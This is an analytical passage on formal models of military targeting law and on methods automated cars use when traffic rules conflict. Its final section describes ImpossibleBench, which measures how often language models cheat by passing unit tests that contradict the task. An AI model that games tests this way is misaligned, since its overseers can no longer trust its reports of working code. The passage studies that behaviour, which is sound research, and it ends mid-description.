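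| Proportionality | Pass (0.1) | Pass (0.4) |
| Minimisation | Pass | Fail |
| Goal | Fail | Pass |
| Treaties | Pass | Pass |

Neither attack passes all five tests, so the model's output would be that no attack meets both the goals and the law. C, the drone attack, passes every legal test but does not achieve what the commander needs, so it is not a real alternative to A, the bomb. Yet A fails only because C has a better ratio. If the drone broke down and C were unavailable, A would pass all five tests.

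The model could often return an empty list when a lawful option exists. Suppose that every option is proportionate and uses a lawful weapon, that half of all options miss the goal, and that an option's ratio is unrelated to the size of its advantage. The option with the best ratio then has a 50 per cent chance of missing the goal, so the model returns an empty list half the time. With ten options, however, the chance that none of them meets the goal is only about one in 1,000. These assumptions are artificial, but if small attacks tend to have better ratios than large ones, false empty results would be even more common.

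An attack that harms no civilians causes the most trouble. Shelling the empty road to the depot might have an advantage of 1 and a harm of 0, so its ratio of harm to advantage is 0. Every attack that might harm civilians has a higher ratio and is eliminated. If the commander's goal requires an advantage of more than 1, the road attack then fails the goal test.

The solution is the repair proved earlier, which is to apply the goal, treaty and proportionality tests first and then run the comparative tests only on the options that pass. This would require no new data or formula.

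Screening by goal gives the commander more power over the result. Suppose a third attack has an advantage of 8 and a harm of 1.6. With a goal of 5, this attack correctly rules out the heavy bomb. A commander who prefers the bomb could raise the goal to 9, which removes the third attack and lets the bomb pass. The model offers some protection against this, because its goals come from strategic and operational guidance issued before anyone analyses the targets. That protection would disappear if a commander could change the goal after seeing the list.

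### How the formulas changed between 2022 and 2023

The 2023 model revises the formulas that the same three researchers published in 2022. It replaces incidental harm, *IH*, with a civilian welfare score, *Civ*, which rises as harm falls.

| Rule | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | If two options have similar advantage, choose the one with less harm | An option fails if another has equal advantage and a higher *Civ* |
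| Proportionality | *IH / MA ≤ p* | *MA ≤ p × Civ* |
| Minimisation | Select an option whose *IH / MA* is lower than every other option's | Select any option whose *MA × Civ* is at least as high as every other option's |

Changing "similar" to "equal" removes the deadlock in case 2. The two bombs' advantages of 10 and 9 are similar but not equal, so the 2023 version of Article 57(3) does not require comparing them, and the larger bomb passes.

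But the change also makes the Article 57(3) test redundant, because any option it rejects would fail minimisation anyway. The test would rarely reject anything, because it applies only when two calculated scores are exactly equal, which will seldom happen. The treaty requires only a "similar" advantage, and the 2023 article still describes the rule as applying to targets with "comparable" advantage. The formula therefore avoids the conflict by leaving out most of the rule.

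Other changes are clear improvements. Read literally, the 2022 formula for Article 57(3) selects whichever target is listed second when two targets' advantages are not similar, so swapping their order changes the choice. The 2023 version makes the same choice in either order.

The 2022 minimisation formula also selects nothing when two options tie for the best ratio. For example, an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4 would tie with one that had an advantage of 5 and a harm of 2. The 2023 version keeps both options and ranks the larger attack first, because the final ranking is based only on military advantage. If the commander needs an advantage of only 5, the top-ranked attack would cause twice as much civilian harm as necessary.

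#### The proportionality formula

The 2023 proportionality formula appears to be reversed. The published article gives it as *MA ≤ p × Civ*, which sets a maximum for military advantage. An attack is therefore more likely to fail the test the more it achieves, and an attack with no military advantage passes however many civilians it kills. Reading *Civ* as harm instead of welfare does not fix this, because attacks would then pass when their harm was large compared with their advantage.

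This is almost certainly a slip, since the article's text describes the rule correctly. Its list of software modules also refers to each formula by a number three higher than its printed number, which suggests an editing problem. If *Civ* is 1 divided by harm, a correct version would be *MA × Civ ≥ 1/p*, which is the same as the 2022 rule.

A programmer who copied the printed formula could get a false empty result even without a banned weapon or a missed goal. Suppose two attacks each have a harm of 4 and a civilian score of 0.25, but the first has an advantage of 10 and the second has 20. If *p* is 40, the printed formula allows a maximum advantage of 10, so it rejects the more useful attack. Minimisation rejects the less useful one. Both attacks fail, even though the second achieves twice as much for the same harm.

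Averaging the civilian score could cause another error. Suppose one attack will certainly cause a harm of 2, and another is equally likely to cause a harm of 1 or 9, an average of 5. If the score is again 1 divided by harm, the first attack scores 0.5 and the second averages about 0.56, so the attack with the higher average harm looks better for civilians. Zurek and colleagues leave the exact scale open, and a developer could avoid the error by averaging the harm before converting it into a score.

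### Does the law compare all attacks at once?

Article 57's minimisation clause concerns means and methods, which suggests comparing different ways of striking the same target. Article 57(3) concerns the choice between targets, which Kwik and colleagues place earlier in planning. Article 57 does not require a commander to put every possible attack on a single list. In the 2023 model, however, the formulas for both rules range over all available options, and the system can run the tests in parallel. One could therefore object that pooling the options creates conflicts that do not exist in the law.

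The objection succeeds against case 2. Both bombs are aimed at the same depot, so there is no choice between targets and only minimisation applies. If they were aimed at different targets, only Article 57(3) would apply. The two attacks could not rule each other out in either situation.

In the goal case, the bomb's lawfulness depends on what the drone would strike. If C is aimed at a different target, minimisation should not compare it with the bomb. Article 57(3) would not require that comparison either, because advantages of 2 and 10 are not similar. The bomb would therefore be lawful. If C is a smaller strike on the same depot, minimisation should compare the two, and the bomb is still ruled out unless the adviser first removes attacks that would not achieve the goal. A banned weapon aimed at the depot would also still rule out the bomb.

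When there are three possible attacks, even separate comparisons can rule out all three. Suppose the commander can attack the depot with either of the bombs from case 2, or attack a railway bridge instead. All three attacks are proportionate, and advantages count as similar if they differ by no more than 1.

| Attack | Advantage | Harm | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bomb on the depot | 10 | 5 | The bridge attack has a similar advantage and less harm |
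| Smaller bomb on the depot | 9 | 4.8 | The larger bomb has a better ratio against the same target |
| Attack on the bridge | 9 | 4.9 | The smaller bomb has the same advantage and less harm |

Comparing the options in sequence always leaves an attack, but which one depends on the order. If the adviser first chooses the best weapon for each target, it eliminates the smaller bomb and then chooses the bridge attack over the larger bomb. If it first chooses the target, it picks the depot because the smaller bomb would do less harm than the bridge attack. It then applies the ratio rule and selects the larger bomb, which would do the most harm of the three.

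The deadlock also depends on treating minimisation as a ratio. If minimisation counts only civilian harm, the smaller bomb comes out better in every comparison. So pooling the options causes some of the model's conflicts, and others come from the ratio formula and from counting options that nobody could use.

### What the tests and simulations measured

Two related papers from 2022 put parts of this approach into computational form. One of them, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022), presented a formal model with an experimental verification at JURIX, an annual conference on legal information systems. The 2023 article says that earlier work verified some of its tests by experiment, and it leaves experiments on the scoring functions and the treaty test for future work. It treats scoring the options as the main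 difficulty, more than the formulas that compare the scores.

The other paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a working paper by Zurek, Taylor Woodcock and two colleagues, offers a way to weigh the incidental harm expected from an attack against its military advantage. It also discusses whether such a model can be explained and how it fits the legal standard of a "reasonable commander". It concerns proportionality, a stand-alone rule, so it does not address conflicts between options. Woodcock later became more doubtful about such tools, or at least more explicit about their limits. In a 2023 article, summarised by the Asser Institute (2023), she concluded that they could not make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires.

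Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands has built a series of simulations, which also cover only proportionality. Maathuis's *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025) uses 1,000 software agents to assess simulated attacks. The model calculates expected collateral damage by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. It calculates military advantage in the same way from the importance of each objective and the chance of achieving it. The agents classified 630 attacks as proportionate and 370 as disproportionate.

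The model uses two thresholds. An attack is proportionate if its advantage is at least α times the damage, and disproportionate if the damage is more than β times the advantage. An attack can meet neither condition, as when α is 2, β is 1, the advantage is 15 and the damage is 10. The simulation nevertheless classified all 1,000 attacks, so it must have used thresholds that left no gap or relied on its separate list of rules.

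Those rules probably explain the result. They classify attacks by injuries, deaths, damage to objects and military advantage. Maathuis's later *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) uses the same four factors and lists 54 possible combinations, 34 of them proportionate under experts' rules. That is 63 per cent, the same share as in the 2025 simulation. If the earlier model used the same rules, drawing combinations at random would have produced about the same result, and the figure does not measure how often real attacks are proportionate.

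The 2026 model adds up such verdicts over 100 time steps. When Maathuis included psychological harm to civilians, the number of proportionate combinations fell from 34 to 30. This drop is plausible, but it results from changing the experts' rules, so the simulation cannot show that the new rules are right.

In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis trained a program by trial and error on 54 combinations of the same kind. It gained 10 points for agreeing with the experts' rule and lost 10 for disagreeing, and eventually classified every combination correctly. These were the combinations it had trained on, so the perfect score shows that it had learned the table, not that it could judge an unfamiliar attack. This paper counts 32 proportionate combinations with psychological harm included, instead of 30.

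The last model, in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, places the verdicts on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each cell begins with a verdict from the experts' rules and then repeatedly adopts the majority verdict of its eight neighbours. This might represent how military units influence each other, but not whether an attack is lawful, which does not depend on whether nearby units have approved theirs. The results also conflict. When only physical harm is included, the share of proportionate verdicts falls from 49 per cent to 2.2 per cent in the paper's text but rises from about 63 per cent to 94 per cent in a table. Neither result is reliable until someone repeats the simulation.

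All four of Maathuis's models evaluate attacks without reference to the commander's alternatives, so they cannot reproduce a conflict between proportionality and minimisation. To test for such a conflict, researchers would need to give a model like that of Zurek and colleagues whole sets of possible attacks and count how often it returned an empty list when experienced military lawyers would have approved at least one attack.

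## Methods for choosing when the rules cannot all be met

An empty list can be acceptable for targeting software such as the model of Zurek and colleagues, because a commander can usually hold fire while the staff look for another plan. But driving software has to do something at every moment, and even stopping affects other traffic. Automated-driving engineers have therefore developed ways to choose when every option breaks a rule.

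Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane ahead of an automated car. The car has three options, and each breaks one rule. Each breach has a weight, invented for this example, that represents how serious it is.

| Option | Rule it breaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Do not obstruct traffic | 6 |
| Cross the solid line to pass | Do not cross a solid line | 4 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | Keep a safe clearance | 10 |

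A designer should first check that the rules really conflict. Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law, *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law*, discusses exceptions, rule conflicts and vague terms as obstacles to programming a car to obey the law. If the traffic code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle, the car can do so lawfully. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider it cumbersome and often intractable to write every such exception into the software beforehand, because so many combinations of rules can clash. The car therefore needs a method for cases its programmers did not foresee.

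### Finding the rules that conflict

The first method identifies which rules cannot be met together. A *minimal conflicting set* is a set of rules that no available option satisfies, but that would become satisfiable if any one rule were dropped. Logicians call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset. A program can find one as follows:

1. List the rules and the available options.
2. Check whether any option satisfies every rule. If one does, there is no conflict.
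3. Remove one rule and check again. If there is still no acceptable option, leave that rule out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for each remaining rule. The rules left at the end form a minimal conflicting set.

Suppose the car's list also includes a speed limit. Removing the speed limit doesn't resolve the conflict, so the program leaves it out. Removing the clearance rule would let the car squeeze past, so the program puts that rule back. It does the same with the line and obstruction rules, so the final list contains all three.

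When there are several conflicts, removing the rules in a different order can produce a different minimal set, and a minimal set is not always the smallest one. Finding the set with the fewest rules takes more work.

The car can obey any two of these three rules. For example, it can keep its clearance and stay behind the line by waiting. A program that compared the rules in pairs would therefore find no conflict. This limits methods that compare only two rules at a time, including the legal maxims that prefer the later or more specific rule.

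Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) formalise the preference for later rules in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*. Their calculus is meant for people who change their minds, such as someone who first says "you must help cook" and later "you cannot help cook". They prove that when two such statements directly conflict, the later one defeats the earlier wherever both apply. They also argue that some apparent conflicts are not real. For example, a duty to cook does not conflict with permission not to help someone else cook, because a person can fulfil the duty in another way. This is useful for checking whether supposed conflicts are real, but the calculus would not help the car at the van, where all three rules are in force at once and none replaces another.

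Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, handles larger sets of norms. Input/output logic derives the obligations in force from a list of conditional norms and a description of the situation. Steen turns this task into a series of satisfiability problems, each a test of whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a set of statements true together. He proves, for four standard versions of the logic, that the finite list of obligations his method produces captures everything the logic derives.

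When the obligations contradict each other, the method finds the sets of norms that are consistent but would become contradictory if any other norm were added. In the worst case it has to check every subset of the norms, which for 30 norms means more than a billion. Steen also uses minimal unsatisfiable subsets, but to work out which norms an incomplete description of the situation triggers.

Steen tested his program on a dispute between two courts. In 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a judgment of the European Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Steen encoded nine norms, and the program found that together they produced a contradiction. It then found three maximal consistent sets. One omits only the German court's claim that the European judgment contained a methodological error. Each of the other two includes that claim but omits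 the European court's opposing view and one of two norms about when a German court must follow a European judgment.

The example shows why a program should not choose a side by counting norms. A program that gave up as few norms as possible would side with the European court, because that requires dropping one norm instead of two. But the number depends on how Steen divided the law into norms and has no bearing on which court was right. Steen's method can instead report only the obligations that all three sets share, such as the European court's duty to interpret the law and not apply it to the case. This answer is cautious but leaves the main dispute open.

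### Ranking the rules

The second method puts the rules in order of importance and protects the higher ones first:

1. Compare the options on the highest rule and keep those that violate it least.
2. Compare the remaining options on the next rule, and again keep those that violate it least.
3. Continue until one option remains or there are no more rules.

This is called a *lexicographic* comparison because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose the ranking at the van is clearance, then line, then obstruction. The clearance rule eliminates squeezing past, and the line rule eliminates crossing, so the car waits, however much traffic it holds up.

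*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that behaved in the same way. Its highest rule was to avoid collisions, followed by rules against crossing lane lines, with speed limits at the bottom. In one scenario the car stopped because the hierarchy ranked breaking a minimum-speed rule as less serious than changing lanes.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible version developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between some or all of them. Under each rule, an outcome scores zero if it complies, and higher the worse the violation. A speed rule might measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If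 the car cannot avoid hitting someone, the collision rule still favors braking, because a slower impact scores lower.

The rulebook has no category for forbidden options because, as Censi and colleagues explain, sometimes every outcome is catastrophic and the car still has to take the least bad one. This approach suits a car that is already moving, but it would be dangerous in a targeting system. If every attack were unlawful, a planner built this way and given only attacks to compare would still recommend one. The options therefore have to include holding fire, and the prohibitions on attack have to rank above the commander's goals.

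A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. In a blocked-lane example, avoiding a blockage is the most important rule, so staying behind the obstacle is the worst option. Lane keeping and clearance are both less important, but neither ranks above the other. The rulebook therefore doesn't determine whether the car should pass too close to the obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary. The car passes close if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses if clearance does. The developer can see from this gap that they still have to decide how to rank the two rules.

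Rules can also have equal priority. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares options by their worst violation among the rules in the same class. In its example, one path has a worst score of 0.1 and another has 0.4, so the first is better. That comparison makes sense only if a score of 0.1 means something similar for every rule in the class.

### Weighting the violations

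The third method gives each rule a weight and chooses the option with the lowest total:

*cost(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)*

Here *vᵢ(x)* is how badly option *x* violates rule *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that rule. At the van, waiting has a violation score of 6, crossing the line 4 and squeezing past 10, so the car crosses the line.

Counting violations would not settle the choice, because each option breaks one rule. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a planner for an autonomous aircraft whose designers verified that it would violate as few ethical concerns as possible. That guarantee is useful only if the concerns are similarly important or the designers can rank them by importance.

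In the van example, weighting gives a different answer from ranking because obstruction has a higher weight than crossing the line but a lower rank. If crossing the line had a weight of 6 and obstruction a weight of 4, the car would wait under both methods.

The methods still differ in how they treat the size of a violation. Suppose the weight of 6 for obstruction represents an expected six-minute wait, at one point per minute. If a tow truck will arrive in three minutes, the weight falls to 3, and the car should also wait under the weighted method. Under the ranking, the car would wait even if the truck took all day, because no amount of obstruction could justify crossing the line.

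This flexibility can be dangerous. If a barrier makes crossing the line impossible, the car can only wait or squeeze past. After more than ten minutes, the penalty for waiting exceeds 10, so the weighted method selects squeezing past, even if someone is standing beside the van changing a tyre. A designer can prevent this by combining the methods. Censi and colleagues let designers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. If clearance ranks first and the other two rules share second place, the car will cross the line to avoid a long wait but never squeeze past to save time.

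#### When weights can reproduce a ranking

Weights can reproduce a ranking of rules exactly if each rule is either broken or not broken. With three rules, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because breaking the highest rule adds 4 to the penalty and breaking both of the others adds only 3. This fails if violations can be of any size, because a large enough violation of a lower rule will outweigh a violation of a higher one, whatever weights the designer chooses.

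Halder and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each violation to one of a fixed number of levels, then combining the levels into a single number in which the higher rules occupy the leading digits. For example, with three rules and eight levels numbered 0 to 7, the score could be

*64 × clearance + 8 × line + obstruction*

The two lower rules can contribute at most 63 points, so they can never outweigh one level of clearance. Standard software can then minimise one number, which is usually easier than solving a separate problem for each rule. But the method ignores differences within a level. If passing at 80 centimetres and passing at 90 centimetres fall into the same level, the choice between them will depend on a less important rule.

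Halder and colleagues prefer rankings partly because weights are hard to set. Suitable weights vary with the scenario, people easily misinterpret them, and rules measured in different units have to be put on a common scale. In an example from Nallur, researchers programmed a robot with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and weighted them with penalties, giving the most important law the largest. Nallur warns that a small typing error in those penalties could reverse the robot's priorities.

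#### Minimising violations with incomplete information

A self-driving car may be unable to determine which rules apply. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic for this problem. In this logic, norms can depend on what a decision-maker believes, and an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without making the whole system contradictory. The best decision is the one with the lowest total weight of violated norms.

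In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an ambulance is approaching a car from behind. One rule, with a weight of 1, requires the car to move right to let the ambulance pass. Another, with a weight of 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. The car cannot detect whether there is a cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case, in which moving right violates the rule with weight 2 and staying put violates the rule with weight 1. The car therefore stays put, although moving would have been better if the lane was clear.

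They prove that this gap between belief and fact disappears under three conditions. Every norm must depend only on what the car believes, and the car's beliefs must be true. The car must also have a definite belief about every norm and fact that its decision does not control, except where the uncertainty is itself part of a norm's condition. The decision that looks best to the car is then also best given the facts. For example, the cyclist rule could forbid moving right whenever the car cannot rule out a cyclist, and the ambulance rule could apply only when the car can rule one out. The two rules then never conflict, so the car doesn't need to weigh them.

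They also prove that, when norms depend on beliefs in this way, a computer can efficiently translate the decision into a standard problem called weighted partial MaxSAT. Some conditions in this problem are mandatory, others carry a penalty if they fail, and the goal is to find the solution with the lowest total penalty. Solving the problem can still take a long time. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the method and test it on realistic cases. They take the weights as given, so their proof cannot show that a cyclist should count for twice as much as a delayed ambulance.

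### Who has to justify the priorities

Someone has to justify the ranking or the weights, because the software only applies them. Censi and colleagues think priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public discussion, with developers settling whatever the regulations leave open. This division is sensible, because a decision on whether automated cars may cross a solid line to keep traffic moving affects everyone on the road, and a manufacturer has no special authority to make it.

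A manufacturer may also have an interest in how the rules are ranked. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, so the car hits the object. In a test with an unavoidable collision, this priority changed the path the car took. Fault may be a good reason to prefer one collision to another, but it does not measure how badly people would be hurt. A company that ranked its own liability above injuries would have to defend that choice to the people its cars might hit.

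The origin of each rule also affects how it may be ranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers rules from traffic law, local culture and consumer expectations. A developer who ranked a customer's wish for a quick journey above a traffic law would need legal permission, even if there were evidence that customers preferred that ranking.

People who set weights do not have to defend the exact numbers. In the original van example, crossing the line is the better choice as long as its weight is below 6. A regulator could therefore ask whether crossing the line is less serious than holding up traffic for six minutes, without deciding whether 4 is the right weight. If reasonable people disagree about that comparison, choosing a more exact weight won't settle the disagreement.

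### Duties that remain after a breach

A car that has to break one rule still has other duties, including *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply when someone breaks another obligation. For example, if the car crosses the solid line, it must give way to oncoming traffic and return to its lane as soon as it safely can. Pummer's claim that a murderer ought at least to murder gently has the same structure.

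These obligations cause trouble in simple logics. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm's standard example has three norms and one fact:

- A person ought to help their neighbour.
- If they help, they ought to tell the neighbour they are coming.
- If they do not help, they ought not to say they are coming.
- They do not help.

In a logic that assumes people fulfil their obligations, the first two norms imply that the person ought to say they are coming, but the third norm and the person's failure to help imply that they ought not to. Steen resolves the contradiction by treating that failure as fixed and setting aside any norm that conflicts with it. The program then derives only that the person ought not to say they are coming.

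This is the right advice about what to do next, but the program's output no longer includes the duty to help, which Steen notes is in principle still in force. A user who saw only the output would not know that the person had broken that duty. Someone who later had to apologise or pay compensation would need that information.

With weighted rules, adding a second penalty handles the same problem. Suppose crossing the line carries a penalty of 4, and failing to give way while crossing adds 1. Crossing carelessly then carries a total penalty of 5, so the car has a reason to be careful even after it has decided to cross. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that any positive weights work, because the penalty for breaking both duties is always higher than the penalty for breaking only the first.

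The second weight, the penalty for failing to give way, can also affect whether the car should break the first rule. If oncoming traffic is so heavy that the car cannot cross without forcing someone to brake, crossing has a total penalty of 5, which is less than the penalty for waiting. If the penalty for failing to give way were 3, the total would be 7 and the car should wait. A designer who chose this weight only to make crossings more careful could also change how often the car crosses.

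### Switching to a fallback

The fourth method is to choose a *fallback* in advance for cases where no option satisfies every rule. A fallback needs a trigger, an action and usually a person who takes over afterwards. The system then doesn't have to compare violations in an emergency, but whoever chooses the fallback still has to compare them.

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act sets a fallback for driverless vehicles. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking road traffic law must put itself into a minimal-risk state ("risikominimaler Zustand"). Under section 1d, this means stopping in the safest possible place and switching on the hazard lights.

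At the van, every way of continuing breaks a rule, so the car stops. The Act then requires it to suggest possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor and send the information needed to judge them. After comparing the options, the software might suggest crossing the solid line and send data showing that the opposite lane is clear. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre so that the car can proceed.

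When harm is unavoidable, the same section requires an accident-avoidance system to take account of the importance of the legal interests at stake. Protecting human life ("der Schutz menschlichen Lebens") has the highest priority, so it ranks above protecting property. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

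UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars that still have a driver, requires a similar fallback. The system must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to respond to a request to take over, or after a severe failure. The fallback is not mainly meant for conflicts between traffic rules.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A car that stops on a railway crossing because the road ahead is blocked could be hit by a train. A designer therefore has to test the fallback against the same rules as the other options and provide an alternative for places where stopping would be dangerous. Holding fire can likewise endanger people whom a commander has a duty to protect.

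Legal advice software can refer unresolved cases to people. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps police check whether they may share data. If no rule gives an answer, the system asks the user for the missing facts most likely to settle the matter. If the applicable rules contradict each other, it records the conflict for an expert, who can correct the rules. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from encoding errors or missing exceptions. This is plausible, since false empty results in targeting models have similar causes. However, correcting the rules later does not help an officer who needs an answer today.

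### A problem that no program can always solve

All four methods assume the software can work out which rules each option breaks. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) proves that no program can always do this, even when one option is clearly right.

In their example, an engineer has written new software for a railway switch, but she may have hidden code in it that would send a train into a group of workers. A robot has her complete source code and must decide whether to release her. It should keep her in custody if any possible input would make the software misdirect a train, and release her otherwise. The robot has no deadline, but it must eventually release her if she is innocent.

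The proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can solve this for every case:

1. Suppose a program *H* could always tell whether another program stops on a given input.
2. Use *H* to build a program *D*. When *D* receives a program, it asks *H* whether that program stops when given its own code. If the answer is yes, *D* runs forever. If the answer is no, *D* stops.
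3. Give *D* its own code. If *D* stops, then *H* must have said that it would, so *D* runs forever. If *D* runs forever, *H* must have said so, and *D* stops.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so *H* cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then apply this result to the railway. For any program, someone could write switch software that runs the program for a number of steps set by the length of the software's input, and misdirects a train if the program stops within that many steps. Some input will cause an accident if and only if the program eventually stops. A robot that could always identify dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result holds even if the engineer guarantees that her software always finishes quickly.

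The proof sets a demanding standard, requiring the robot to always reach a correct judgment about every possible piece of software. It also assumes that the robot's computer is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, as all known digital computers are. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human could do better, and they accept that the problematic cases might be rare.

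The proof by Englert and colleagues does not show that conflicting rules make the choice impossible for every machine. In the railway example the rules do not conflict, and the robot's difficulty is finding out which option they require. At the van, the car has three options and three rules, so a program can check all nine combinations once the car has estimated each option's effects. Those estimates may be wrong, but errors of prediction are different from the impossibility the proof establishes.

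The result matters more for a machine that must judge other software, such as a weapon with its own targeting program. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a formal proof that their software meets its specification. A computer can check a proof even though it cannot always find one. The robot could then release any engineer who provided a valid proof, but an innocent engineer who could not find one would have to stay in custody or rely on someone else's judgement.

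## How people and language models respond to impossible requirements

An engineer who cannot prove that her software is safe has to rely on someone else's judgement, as does a commander asking whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Experiments show that well-informed people disagree widely about when civilian harm is excessive. Researchers have tested language models by giving them tasks that nobody can complete honestly and counting how often they break a rule to pass.

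### How far experts agree on proportionality

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule in war. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's article *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. They read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

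The academics and officers understood the principle and, unlike the public, adjusted their answers to the factors that ought to matter. But neither group reached reasonable agreement on how much harm was acceptable. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would provide a coefficient for converting a target's military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths, but the experts could not.

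That coefficient serves the same purpose as the threshold of 0.6 in case 1. People who disagree about its value can also disagree about whether any attack is lawful. In case 1, the heavy bomb's ratio of harm to benefit is 0.50 and the small missile's is 0.80. Suppose three judges use different thresholds but agree on everything else, including that the missile achieves the aim and that only lawful attacks count as alternatives.

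| Threshold | Heavy bomb | Small missile | Lawful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Disproportionate | Disproportionate | None |
| 0.6 | Proportionate | Disproportionate | Bomb |
| 0.9 | Proportionate, but the missile does less harm | Proportionate | Missile |

If the commander also has a duty to protect that only an attack could fulfil, the judge with the threshold of 0.4 finds every option unlawful. The other judges each approve an attack, but not the same one. The most permissive judge chooses the missile, which kills fewer people than the bomb, because that judge considers the missile proportionate and therefore a lawful alternative.

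The experiment does not show that real experts would split in this way over the depot. It covered only two scenarios, and the number of deaths a person permits combines two judgements, since someone who allows few may think the target is worth little or may give civilian lives more weight. Military staff, unlike survey respondents, can also question each other's reasons. Discussion might narrow the disagreement, or junior officers might defer to the most senior person present.

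Some verdicts don't depend on the threshold for excessive civilian harm. A banned weapon is unlawful at any threshold, and judges who disagree about the threshold can still agree on which attack would kill fewer civilians. Comparative rules may therefore produce more agreement than the proportionality rule, except where judges must first decide which attacks are proportionate enough to compare.

The Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than the American ones. Daniel Statman, another of the researchers, called the Israelis far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the sample were American. Survey answers also do not show what either army does in combat. The difference still matters to allies who plan attacks together, because their advisers could apply the same treaty rule to the same plan and reach opposite conclusions.

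Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute responds to the disagreement by focusing on the procedures an army uses to reach its decision and to investigate the harm afterwards. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. They propose viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character. This could be useful in training officers, but an adviser given two plans still has to approve or reject each one.

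### How the description of a case affects the answer

People's answers also depend on what they know about the victims. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch) reports five experiments with 2,204 participants about a pilot who must decide whether to bomb a dangerous enemy target when the bombing would also kill a bystander. Few participants endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when they didn't know who the bystander was.

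Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so a lawyer should not count an unidentified bystander's death as a smaller harm than a civilian's. The experiments measured whether people found the bombing acceptable, not whether they could apply the treaty, and legal advisers might do better. But an adviser's report that refers to "two unidentified persons" could make an attack seem more acceptable than one that refers to two civilians.

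Legal training seems to help with some effects of this kind. *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (van Aaken and Sarel, 2025) reports experimental evidence that professional judges apply proportionality analysis rationally, although they remained susceptible to other biases in unrelated decisions. This is compatible with the disagreement among experts on war, because two judges who consistently apply different thresholds, such as 0.4 and 0.6, will always disagree about the bomb.

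A commander who hears that every option is unlawful has to judge the advice as well as the attack, and might hold fire, ask for new plans or look for a more agreeable adviser. Neither the casualty survey nor the pilot experiments tested which of these people do. The survey does suggest one reason for resistance, since a commander who knows that experts disagree can reasonably suspect that another adviser would have approved the bomb. That suspicion is fair if the adviser rejected the bomb because its ratio of 0.50 exceeded the adviser's threshold of 0.4, but much less fair if the plan relied on a banned weapon.

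### Coding tasks that cannot be passed honestly

Programmers check their code with *unit tests*, which run part of it and compare the result with the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters such tests so that they contradict the written description of the task. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test expects it to report that 7 is not prime. Only code that violates the description can pass, so the paper counts every pass as cheating.

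Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. In the one-off version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, an added test contradicts a correct one, so a program can pass both only by cheating. The tasks were 103 self-contained programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection and 349 repairs to real software projects from the SWE-bench collection. For the repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original solution or with the code left unchanged.

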